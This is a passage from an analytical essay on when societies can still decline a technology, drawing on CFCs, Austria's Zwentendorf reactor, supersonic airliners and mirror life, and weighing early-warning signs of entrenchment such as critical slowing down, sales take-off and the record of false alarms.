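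Agreement has not yet produced much law. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists as still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect. One difficulty is deciding what a rule should cover. Individual mirror molecules are not alive, cannot reproduce, and could make useful medicines. A rule limited to finished mirror cells would leave almost no time for enforcement, but extending it to every mirror molecule would sacrifice medical research, most of which would never lead to such cells.

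If mirror life becomes feasible in ten years, the chance to decline it closes around 2036. The parties to the weapons convention took 13 years just to agree to start work on rules. At that pace, a mirror life treaty would not reach the same stage until 2039. Funders can act much faster, as the NIH did in 1975. They could refuse to fund the work now and leave the treaty for later, though that would not stop a government or a rich individual who did not need their money.

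Mirror life is therefore a promising example but not yet a success. Scientists have declined something they could not have built for at least another decade and that earns nobody a profit today. Their refusal will be tested when the work gets easier, and the people deciding then may not be the ones who signed the statements.

### Were these technologies simply unwanted?

A sceptic could say that restraint was easy in all these cases because hardly anybody wanted the technologies. If so, they would tell us little about whether institutions can refuse something valuable.

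Recombinant DNA is the best counterexample. The biologist Joshua Lederberg predicted in 1974 that it might completely change how the pharmaceutical industry made products such as insulin, and Stanford thought it worth patenting. Scientists badly wanted to use it in their own research. They still paused, though only for some experiments and for seven months, and Cohen and Boyer could sign the letter calling for the pause while pursuing their patent. The case shows that people will delay a technology they want, but not that they will give one up.

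The sceptic has a better case where the refusal was meant to last, because those refusals gave up much less than refusing aircraft or antibiotics would have. Some armies wanted blinding lasers enough to build prototypes and plan purchases, but none needed them to win a war. Mirror molecules have commercial uses, but the main reason to make a living mirror cell is scientific curiosity.

But demand was low partly because the people who drew up the limits targeted what they feared and banned as little as they could of what others wanted. The laser protocol still allowed range-finders and bomb guidance. The biologists of 1974 deferred two types of experiment and let most of the others continue. Such a limit is much harder to draw for autonomous weapons, because campaigners fear the same ability that armies want, which is to attack without an operator.

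Low demand alone was not enough to make institutions decline in time, either. In 2013 British ministers told Parliament that they had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. They may not have been entirely candid, but few armies then relied on such weapons, and a ban would have disrupted little. Governments held talks instead of agreeing to a ban, and demand grew. Early in a technology's life, it is often impossible to tell whether anyone will eventually want it. If an institution waits for strong demand before it takes refusal seriously, its chance to decline easily has usually begun to close.

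## Which closings went unseen, and which could be reversed?

The chance to decline a technology can close without anyone noticing, and it can also stay open long after it seems to have closed. For more than forty years, nobody seriously considered refusing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because nobody knew of anything wrong with them. By the time two chemists worked out the danger in 1974, people all over the world relied on CFCs in refrigerators, foam and hair spray. Governments still eliminated nearly all of them later, at a modest cost. Austria rejected a nuclear power station after building it, and the US Congress abandoned a supersonic airliner that airlines already wanted to buy.

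### CFCs

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. According to *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020), a Belgian chemist first made one in 1891 but saw no commercial use for it. Around 1930 a General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, turned CFCs into an industrial product. Refrigerators then ran on substances such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people, catch fire or explode if they leaked. CFCs were stable, did not burn and had very low toxicity. Even a very cautious regulator would have welcomed them in 1930, because they replaced dangerous refrigerants and had no known dangers themselves.

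Manufacturers' own reports, collected in AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, show how the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, grew and declined.

| Year | Tonnes produced | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 544 | First years of production |
| 1945 | 20,457 | End of the Second World War |
| 1960 | 149,142 | Production spreading beyond the United States |
| 1974 | 812,522 | First warning about the ozone layer |
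| 1982 | 599,482 | After the first bans on spray cans |
| 1987 | 806,776 | Montreal Protocol signed |
| 2000 | 34,464 | Phase-out nearly complete in rich countries |

Anyone who looked at these figures in 1960 could have seen that CFCs were becoming harder to give up. But so were most successful products, and nobody had a reason to single out CFCs.

Scientists discovered the danger partly by luck. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented, which could measure gases in air at one part per trillion. He wanted to use CFCs to trace how air moves between the hemispheres. A funding panel had turned him down because it thought such measurements were impossible. He found CFCs all the way south and concluded that nothing in the lower atmosphere was removing them.

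Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read Lovelock's results and suggested that his new colleague Mario Molina find out where the CFCs ended up. In June 1974 they reported that the gases slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Schummer notes that the work took four months because other scientists had already published all the necessary data. Someone might have found the danger a little earlier, but probably not decades earlier, since Lovelock's measurements were new and chemists had only recently become interested in threats to the stratosphere.

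Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray, the easiest use to give up. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) puts these sprays at about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Many American consumers boycotted them, and in 1975 world production of the two main CFCs fell by 14%, though a recession probably contributed. In tonnes, this was the largest drop in any year before the treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, and Canada and a few Nordic countries also phased them out. The European Community settled in 1979 for a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

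These measures limited total production only temporarily. Governments had removed the use that was easiest to eliminate, but growth in harder uses and in other countries made up the difference. By 1987 production was almost back to its 1974 level. Production of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, more than doubled between 1980 and 1987.

In May 1985 British scientists reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version was fairly weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* described its aim as halving CFC consumption by the end of the century. But governments could tighten it as the science improved, and did so repeatedly. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, first promised to phase out production after NASA reported in March 1988 that the ozone layer was thinning faster than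 expected.

Substitutes then appeared quickly. In January 1988, after a year of research, AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant oils that could replace half of CFC-113 use within a year. That May, American food packagers agreed to give up CFC-12 within a year. HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, was developed and tested in the 1970s, but nobody sold it commercially until governments had adopted the Protocol. The companies reporting to AFEAS made 189 tonnes of it in 1990 and 132,013 tonnes in 2000. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a neglected alternative stays unattractive because nobody gains experience with it. The Protocol gave manufacturers a reason to gain that experience.

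An official trying to estimate the cost of giving up CFCs in 1975 would therefore have had little information. The US government's Council on Environmental Quality and Federal Council for Science and Technology published a report on CFCs in the mid-1970s, but some preliminary results from the Commerce Department arrived too late for them to analyse. Willi and colleagues know of no credible cost-benefit analysis from that decade, because nobody could work out the cost without knowing what would replace CFCs. They write that few consumers noticed the change when it eventually came.

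Willi and colleagues argue that the world could have made most of these changes from 1975, using technology that already existed or soon would. Some of their assumptions look optimistic, although they call them conservative. They assume that 97% of CFCs would have disappeared from sprays worldwide in 1975, but North America took until 1978. They also assume that all use of CFC-113 could have stopped in 1975, but AT&T's 1988 fluid could replace only half of it. Their case is much stronger for sprays, because North America made the change within four years of the warning.

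The chemicals that replaced CFCs caused problems of their own. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still damaged ozone, though usually at most a tenth as much as the main CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

### A finished power station

Austria's only nuclear power station stands at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. Construction began in 1971 and cost several billion schillings, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. By 1978 the plant was ready to start. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it but put the question to a referendum. On 5 November, 50.47% of voters rejected the plant, a majority of about 30,000 votes.

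Parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission on 15 December, less than six weeks later. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls this the first national law of its kind.

Many people voted for reasons that had little to do with reactors. The main opposition party suddenly turned against nuclear power, and its members campaigned especially hard after Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a paper by the market research company GfK, reports that the result surprised Austrian politicians. Kreisky did not resign, and he won the next election. The majority was so small that a slightly different campaign would have opened the plant. Zwentendorf is therefore good evidence that a country can refuse a technology at this stage, though it gives little reason to rely on institutions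 to do so.

The plant's website, on its page *after the referendum*, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or 1.02 billion euros, which is about 135 euros for each person then living in Austria. The total includes more than six years of maintenance after the vote, until the owners agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985. Part of the money therefore paid to keep the plant in working order in case Austria reversed its refusal.

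The construction money was gone whichever way Austrians voted, so it was not a cost of refusing. They gave up the cheap electricity that the finished plant could have produced, and had to get it elsewhere. They had plenty of hydropower, and a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr later took over much of the plant's intended role. Burning coal caused pollution, so refusing the reactor also did some harm.

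The vote also came just before start-up, which would have made refusal much more expensive. Because the reactor had never run, its fuel could still be sold and its building was not radioactive. No household or factory yet depended on its power. The owners were public electricity companies, so the government did not face private investors demanding compensation. It also helped that some of the trained staff found work in Germany's nuclear industry. After a few years of operation, Austria would have had to store spent fuel, dismantle a contaminated building and replace a working source of electricity.

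### Two supersonic airliners

In June 1963, six months after Britain and France had agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States planned to build a larger, faster one. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 and was building two prototypes by early 1971. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars, and 26 airlines had reserved delivery slots for 122 aircraft.

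Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports and the sonic booms that supersonic aircraft would make across the country. From 1970 they also warned of damage to the ozone layer. Scientists first worried about water vapour in the exhaust, which turned out to matter little, and then about nitrogen oxides. The question was far from settled when Congress voted, but the debate helped turn chemists' attention to the stratosphere shortly before Rowland and Molina began their work on CFCs.

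The House of Representatives voted against further funding on 18 March 1971, and the Senate followed on 24 March by 51 votes to 46. The House reversed its position in May, but within those two months the decision to stop had become expensive to undo. Boeing said that starting again would cost between $500 million and $1 billion more, and the Senate refused.

Congress could cancel Boeing's supersonic airliner so late because it had to approve the money every year and nobody was using the aircraft yet. Thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs, which hurt Seattle badly. Airlines had reserved the aircraft, which showed interest and could easily be mistaken for dependence, but they could keep flying ordinary jets.

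Supporters warned that the United States would fall behind in aviation if it stopped developing a supersonic airliner. Its rivals went ahead, and it made hardly any difference. Concorde entered service in 1976 with only British Airways and Air France, which flew 14 between them. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Nobody could have been sure in 1971 that fuel prices and noise restrictions would make such aircraft unattractive, so the United States was somewhat lucky that its rivals gained so little from them.

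Britain had tried to leave the Concorde project much earlier, in October 1964, when a newly elected Labour government wanted to cut spending and no prototype had flown. But the treaty of November 1962 divided the costs equally and had no clause allowing either country to withdraw. Government lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court of Justice and might win heavy damages, so early in 1965 Britain agreed to continue. By most accounts, British ministers had wanted a firm treaty to stop the French from backing out. If so, the treaty was deliberately made difficult to leave, as in the arrangements Oliver Williamson described.

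A simple example shows what such a treaty does to the cost of leaving. Suppose that finishing the aircraft will cost each government another 100 and give it benefits worth 60. Each loses 40 by continuing, and both would avoid that loss by stopping together. But if a government that leaves alone must pay the other 50, leaving costs more than staying, so neither leaves. Each also has a reason to keep quiet about its doubts, because the other may give up first and pay. (The real French government was keener on Concorde than the British one, so it might not have agreed to stop anyway.)

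The estimated cost of developing Concorde rose from around £150 million at the signing to more than £1 billion. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan American and TWA, the two most important foreign customers, dropped theirs in January 1973. The British and French governments still went on. The commercial case favoured stopping, but they had made stopping harder than the Americans had.

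### What kept late refusal affordable

The cases differ in several ways that affect the cost of refusing late.

| Case and date | Alternative | Who had to agree | Who already depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Available for many uses, and soon for most others | Dozens of governments, but few large manufacturers | Owners of refrigerators and air conditioners, and many industries |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Hydropower, coal and imports | Austrian voters and parliament | Nobody |
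| American airliner, 1971 | Ordinary jets | Congress | No airline or passenger, though some workers |
| Concorde, 1964 | Ordinary jets | Britain and France together | No airline or passenger, though some workers |

The amount already spent is a poor guide to whether a country can still withdraw. Austria had finished paying for construction and still refused, while Britain had spent relatively little on Concorde in 1964 and could not get out. Who had the power to stop the project mattered more. Congress alone could end the American airliner, but Britain could leave Concorde only if France agreed or if Britain was willing to pay for breaking their agreement.

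Zwentendorf and the American airliner could be abandoned late largely because nobody depended on them yet, but the phase-out of CFCs shows that a technology can be withdrawn even after it has many users. Hundreds of millions of refrigerators contained CFCs in 1987. Nobody had to throw them away, because governments restricted new production of CFCs and let the old machines wear out, and technicians learned to recover and recycle the gas. Similarly, filling stations sold leaded and unleaded petrol side by side, so drivers could keep their older cars. Refusing a technology late is much easier if old equipment can keep running while buyers move to something else.

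This approach needs a good substitute. For CFCs, it also helped that the companies with the most to lose could profit from the replacements. They knew how to make fluorine compounds, had the customers, and could expect a ban to push those customers towards their new products. DuPont had reason to prefer an orderly change under a treaty to a series of national bans. If the best substitutes had all come from other industries, the manufacturers would probably have resisted for longer.

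Reversing a technology's adoption also requires being able to stop people who are determined to keep it. No treaty could remove the recipe for CFCs, which has been public for generations, but making useful quantities requires factories, and the gases can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, in breach of the Protocol. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. A spreading organism would be harder to stop because it makes its own copies. A developer also cannot recall an AI model that others have downloaded, though it can withdraw one that runs only on its own computers.

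These conditions come from a handful of cases, most of which were included because somebody managed to refuse, so they cannot show how often late refusal works. The cases do show that an observer who treats spending, sales or advance orders as proof that it is too late to refuse will sometimes give up too soon.

### The cost of stopping and the harm already done

A technology can remain easy to stop while it does damage that nobody can undo. The thirteen years between the 1974 warning about CFCs and the 1987 Montreal Protocol mattered a great deal, although the early bans and the Protocol are usually described as one success. According to the AFEAS figures, companies produced about 9 million tonnes of the two main CFCs from 1975 to 1987, compared with about 7.5 million tonnes in all the years up to 1974. By 2000, 63% of their total production of these CFCs dated from after the warning.

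Most of that gas eventually escaped. Governments could shut the factories, but they could not collect the gas once it was in the atmosphere. Willi and colleagues give average atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. With those lifetimes, nearly half of the CFC-11 and about two-thirds of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1987 were still there in 2026.

The delay's effect on people's health is harder to estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States. Those figures compare the Protocol with no action at all, so they don't measure the harm from acting in 1987 instead of 1975. Willi and colleagues find that action in the 1970s would have made the ozone hole smaller and led to an earlier recovery. They also say the delay was not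 unreasonable, since the science was disputed and forecasters did not expect noticeable damage until the middle of the twenty-first century. The ozone hole appeared more than half a century earlier than forecast.

Permanent damage can make it right to decline a technology at once, even when declining later is certain to cost no more. In the earlier worked example, declining cost 10, the technology had a 0.2 probability of proving harmful, and waiting cost only 2 on average if the institution could still decline for 10 later. Suppose that a harmful technology also does 50 of irreversible damage during the wait. The average cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × (10 + 50), or 12, which is more than the 10 it costs to decline now, so the institution should not wait.

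Officials are likely to make this mistake because one cost is easier to see than the other. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and fall later on people who are harder to identify. In 1975, a spray can manufacturer could say what a ban would cost it, but nobody could name the people who would get skin cancer without one.

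Zwentendorf and the American airliner did no such damage because neither ever went into use. Refusing them late wasted money but left nothing to clean up. CFCs did go into use, and the consequences are still visible. In November NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years, mainly because of unusual weather. It would have been larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had remained at their peak level of 2000. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2026), so neither year is much evidence of the trend.

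NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2022 international assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Emissions from chemical manufacturing and debris from spacecraft could delay this by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Even without that delay, the Antarctic ozone layer would recover 79 years after the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

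## Which signs preceded entrenchment, and how reliable are they?

Governments eliminated nearly all CFCs even though companies had made them for more than fifty years, so decades of rising production were a poor sign that it was too late to refuse. A good sign would appear early enough to act on and would be absent where the chance to decline stayed open. The table compares seven possible signs across the cases.

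"Notice" in the table is the time between the sign's appearance and the closing of the chance to decline. For leaded petrol, the closing is January 1926, when the medical committee cleared the fuel. For the hydrogen bomb, it is the first test in November 1952, and for missiles with several warheads, it is their deployment in June 1970.

| Sign | Closings it preceded | Notice | Who could see it | Where it appeared but declining stayed possible |
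|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled decisive test | Hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads | About 6 months for the bomb, 22 months from the first multiple-warhead test | Officials, and foreign governments once missiles flew | Zwentendorf, where voters prevented the start-up |
| Equipment that works only with the technology | Leaded petrol, but only as a forecast | 9 months from Henderson's forecast | Carmakers and refiners | CFC refrigerators |
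| Alternatives disappearing | None (it came afterwards with leaded petrol and light-water reactors) | None | Buyers and rival manufacturers | CFCs, Betamax |
| More actors able to use it | Autonomous weapons, where the closing is gradual | Several years | Researchers, suppliers and intelligence agencies | Recombinant DNA, blinding lasers, supersonic airliners |
| An organised lobby | Leaded petrol | At least 8 months | Anyone | The American airliner, American reactors, CFCs |
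| Burden of proof on those who would decline | Leaded petrol, hydrogen bomb | Present from the start | Anyone who knew what question the experts had to answer | Blinding lasers |
| Coming loss of a verification method | Hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads | 3 years for the bomb, about 1 year for the warheads | Technical advisers, and later a senator | None |

The coming loss of a verification method has the best record, but that record rests on only two cases, both American weapons programmes of the Cold War. The sign also matters only when a refusal depends on checking up on a rival, and governments banned blinding lasers without any inspections. Even the loss was partly reversible, since the START treaty of 1991 eventually let American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles, though by then each side had thousands of them.

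A scheduled test at least comes with a date, but a project with a test date usually also has a budget and powerful supporters, as Bush found in 1952. Zwentendorf's planned start-up was a similar event. It should not count as a false alarm, because running the reactor would have made refusal much more expensive. Signing a contract can have the same effect as a test. Britain lost its cheap way out of Concorde when it signed a treaty without an exit clause, and ministers knew the date and the terms beforehand.

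Equipment that needs a technology is easy to count, but the count is harder to interpret. Old refrigerators and cars slowed the move away from CFCs and leaded fuel but did not prevent it. Henderson's forecast was useful because he made it before most of the equipment existed.

The disappearance of alternatives tends to come too late to serve as a warning. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors in 1969, when light-water reactors had already prevailed. Alternatives can also seem to be absent when they exist. HFC-134a existed for years before anyone sold it, and in 1925 the makers of leaded petrol denied that any substitute existed while one of them was selling one.

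Growth in the number of capable actors matters most when any one of them could undermine the others' refusal. Three supersonic airliners were under development in the 1960s, but the United States could cancel its own without anyone else's agreement. Autonomous weapons are different, because each army that acquires them gives the others a reason not to give them up.

An organised lobby is a weak sign because most technologies that anyone wants have one. In the mid-1970s the American nuclear industry had 191 plants under construction, under licensing review, on order or announced. Hansen and Tickner report that utilities had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The utilities acted mostly for financial reasons, not safety, but their decisions show that a full order book is weak evidence of entrenchment. Food irradiation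 also had a powerful sponsor, the US Department of Defense, which funded much of the early research. Regulators nevertheless withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses until the 1980s.

The burden of proof did not shift shortly before the chance closed in any of these cases. With leaded petrol, it lay on the critics from the beginning. Knowing who bears the burden therefore doesn't help predict when a chance will close, though it may help predict whether anyone will act on a warning. Supporters of the American airliner had to win a funding vote every year, while Ethyl only had to wait for a committee to find no good grounds for a ban.

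A sign is weak evidence that a chance to decline is closing if it also often appears when the chance stays open. Suppose that one in five such chances is about to close, and that a lobby forms before 90% of closings but also in 60% of the cases where the chance stays open. Seeing a lobby then raises the probability of closing from 20% to only 27%. In the earlier worked example, declining was worthwhile only if that probability exceeded 57%.

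### Slower recovery from shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that do not depend on the details of a case. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many complex systems, from ecosystems to financial markets, may show the same signals as they approach a tipping point, where they suddenly shift to a different state. The main signal is critical slowing down, in which a system that is losing stability takes longer to recover from small shocks, as a marble rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a deep one.

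A simple equation shows what to measure:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *α* · *x*<sub>t</sub> + *ε*<sub>t</sub>

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is how far the system is from its normal state at time *t*, *ε*<sub>t</sub> is a new random shock, and *α* is the fraction of the old disturbance that remains after one step. The value of *α* is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one value of *x* and the next. When *α* is high, old disturbances accumulate and raise the variance of *x*, which equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *α*².

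If the autocorrelation *α* is 0.5, three-quarters of a shock fades in two steps, and the system's variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If *α* rises to 0.9, the same recovery takes 14 steps and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks. At *α* = 1 the system no longer recovers. An observer who sees both autocorrelation and variance rising may therefore suspect that a tipping point is near.

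Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for such signals in the British market for used electric cars. They used daily figures from Auto Trader, a British car-selling website, to measure electric cars' share of advert views from 2018 to July 2023. They call the signals "opportunity" signals because they welcome the change, but someone hoping to decline the new technology would read them as a warning that the old one was losing its hold on the market.

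Two government announcements of a ban on new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices each made interest in electric cars jump. Interest fell back each time, but this took more than six times as long after the June 2022 jump as after the November 2020 one. The autocorrelation and variance of interest also rose over the whole period. Interest in electric cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 appeared to tip in December 2022.

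The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Boulton and colleagues calculated their indicators over two-year windows, so one large spike affects every window that contains it, as the referee Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out in the paper's published review. Another referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to conclude from a few episodes that the market would switch to electric cars. Boulton and colleagues accept that five events are too few to test whether recovery really slowed, and most of their results for separate price ranges were not statistically significant.

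They also suggest a simpler cause for the upturn in 2023. Sales of new electric cars jumped in 2020, many of those cars were on three-year leases, and prices fell when the cars reached the second-hand market. Anybody who counted the leases in 2020 could have predicted this without statistical analysis.

Later sales only partly settle the matter. SMMT's *Used EV market enjoys record uptake as one in 25 buyers switch* reports that sales of used battery electric cars in Britain grew 44.4% in a year, reaching 4.0% of the used car market in the third quarter of 2025. Petrol and diesel cars still made up 89.2%, according to TransportXtra's *Used EV market sees one in 25 buyers switch over summer*. In July 2026, dealers at a trade meeting heard that the tipping point was happening now, according to Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026). A tipping point is the start of a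 change, so these figures do not refute the signal. But nearly three years after the supposed tipping point, petrol and diesel cars still dominated, and the signal had not indicated how long that would last.

### Testing signs only on known disasters

Even many successful detections would be weak evidence if researchers had looked only at systems that tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. The prosecution argued that an innocent person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. But in a city of millions, several innocent people may match, so a match alone does not prove guilt.

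Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept the environment constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations still collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, autocorrelation and variance were more likely to rise than in the model's runs generally. A population that crosses the threshold by bad luck must do so through a rapid run of losses, which looks like a system recovering more slowly from disturbances. Someone who tested these indicators only on the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that the indicators had detected a deteriorating environment.

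The two researchers also fitted a specific mathematical model of an approaching tipping point. This method gave no false signals in the 266 cases, but they warn that the same problem can still affect it. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large swing can produce the same misleading pattern, whether or not the system ends up in a new state.

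The table of historical cases has this weakness too. It includes leaded petrol and the hydrogen bomb because somebody lost the chance to decline them, and a search through the preceding years will nearly always find a lobby or an approaching weapons test. The last column of the table therefore matters more than the second. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which avoid the problem because researchers see every outcome, but nobody can repeat these historical cases.

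Epilepsy offers a better test of slowing down, since seizures recur in the same people. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined long brain recordings from 28 patients and found no sign of it before 105 seizures. Scheffer and colleagues, quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), single out systems such as lakes, where people can watch repeated transitions and may learn where the thresholds are. A country has no such chance to learn, because it adopts a given technology only once.

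Recent work has moved away from relying on this one signal. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), which uses a simple climate model, recommends separately examining how a system recovers, how chance might push it out of its present state, and how its spatial pattern is changing. The method is least promising for technologies where the window for declining closes suddenly. For example, the world did not become slower to recover from small shocks in the months before the first hydrogen bomb test.

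### Predicting when sales take off

Marketing researchers have had more success with an easier problem, identifying when a new product's sales will take off. Many household products sell slowly for years before sales take off, rising by more than 400% on average. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) found that managers knew little about this pattern and tended to forecast steady growth. Across 16 kinds of product introduced after the Second World War, take-off came an average of six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level and market penetration was only 1.7%. Products launched before the war had taken 18 years.

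Golder and Tellis built a model that estimates the chance of take-off in each year, mainly from price and market penetration. Its predictions of the take-off year were off by an average of 1.9 years when made at a product's launch and 1.2 years when made one year ahead. An error of 1.2 years is large for an event expected the next year, but the forecasts were still much better than none.

Take-off is a useful sign because it comes early. At 1.7% penetration, few people would lose much if a government refused the product, but the number who would is about to grow very fast. However, six years is less than half the time governments needed just to start work on rules for autonomous weapons.

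The averages may not apply to other products or places. *Global Takeoff of New Products* compares 16 products in 31 countries and finds that the time to take-off varies widely with wealth, culture and the type of product. Take-off was fastest in Japan and Norway. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) discuss another possible sign, the arrival of new firms. This is the commercial version of growth in the number of capable actors. Many new firms entered the markets for radios and jet engines in the early years, but relatively few began selling dishwashers or vacuum cleaners. Earlier studies also treated entry and prices as independent causes of take-off, but firms may enter a market or cut prices because they expect sales to grow.

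None of this works for a weapon or a laboratory technique that has no retail price. A take-off also doesn't show whether a technology is harmful, since dishwashers had one too.

### How often are warnings false?

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* are the best-known collection of ignored warnings. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. In the second volume, nine chapters on health hazards describe ignored warnings, and in another, Hansen and Tickner look for false alarms.

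That chapter updates the count of 88 alleged false alarms first published by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Besides the four genuine false alarms, it lists 28 real risks and 32 unsettled cases. Regulators had never acted on another 11. Seven more were harmful in some way that the critics had overlooked, and six involved a trade-off between risks.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the count relies on questionable criteria for classifying uncertain risks as real, such as accepting deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could lead to false alarms being classified as real risks, which could also explain why the count found only four false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they have made their judgements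 as transparent as possible so that others can repeat the exercise.

Cox's objection is a serious one, and the definition matters at least as much. Leaving aside the unsettled and mixed cases, the list contains 28 real risks and four false alarms, so one in eight was false. If the 11 unregulated alarms were all mistaken as well, the share would be 15 out of 43, or about a third. (They were not all mistaken, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

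A separate count gives a higher rate of false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (about 42%) false, according to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. The two counts differ on the 1959 American scare that a weedkiller used on cranberries might cause cancer, which the review calls a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner call unsettled.

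Mazur also found that warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when a government agency or campaign group issued them. They were also more often valid when they did not follow a run of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. But Rachel Carson's valid warning about pesticides in *Silent Spring* met neither condition, because she was writing as a journalist and readers still remembered the cranberry scare.

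Neither count covers warnings that a chance to decline is closing. The nearest example among the 88 is probably swine flu, because officials had to act before a deadline. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. One federal adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute. They had good reason, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks.

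The government vaccinated 40 million people and stopped in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Swine flu did not return that winter. The officials had been sensible about their deadline, but they were wrong to expect an epidemic. An institution can make the same mistake with a technology if it correctly sees that refusal will soon be difficult and then refuses something harmless.

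False alarms did less harm where people had another way of doing the same job. Hansen and Tickner note that when regulators held back food irradiation, the effect on consumers was small because better hygiene could also make food safer. Good alternatives also limit the harm from declining a technology too late. For example, they made it easier to get rid of CFCs.

### Signs that leave time to act

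The amount of notice needed depends on who has to act. Six months gave President Truman ample time to postpone a test, but it was far too little to negotiate a treaty with Stalin.

The earliest signs came from plans and from an understanding of how the technology worked. Three years before the first thermonuclear test, Fermi and Rabi saw, without any data on such weapons, that a test ban could be checked from a distance. A start-up date, a contract without an exit clause or a set of three-year leases can be just as informative, because each describes something that has yet to happen. These signs are often secret or commercially confidential, so an outsider may need legal powers or an inside contact to see them.

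Signs taken from behaviour usually become clear only after the change they signal. Nobody can be sure of a take-off until that year's sales figures are in, and buyers' choices in Arthur's model don't reveal where the barrier is until the market has crossed it. By the time alternatives have disappeared from the shops, their makers may have gone out of business. An official counting cars that needed leaded petrol in 1925 would have found very few, and would have done better to ask carmakers what fuel their next engines would need.

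## Can the date for deciding be set in advance?

If an institution knows roughly when declining will become much harder and how long its own procedures take, it can count back to the last date when a decision would still be useful, without waiting for a sign. This also needs a forecast, but the institution can make it years ahead and correct it along the way.

### Counting back

Estimates of the closing date and the lead time are usually wrong, so the institution should add a margin. A decision is then due when

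*R* = *L* + *M*,

where *R* is the estimated time left until the window closes, *L* is the lead time and *M* is the margin for error.

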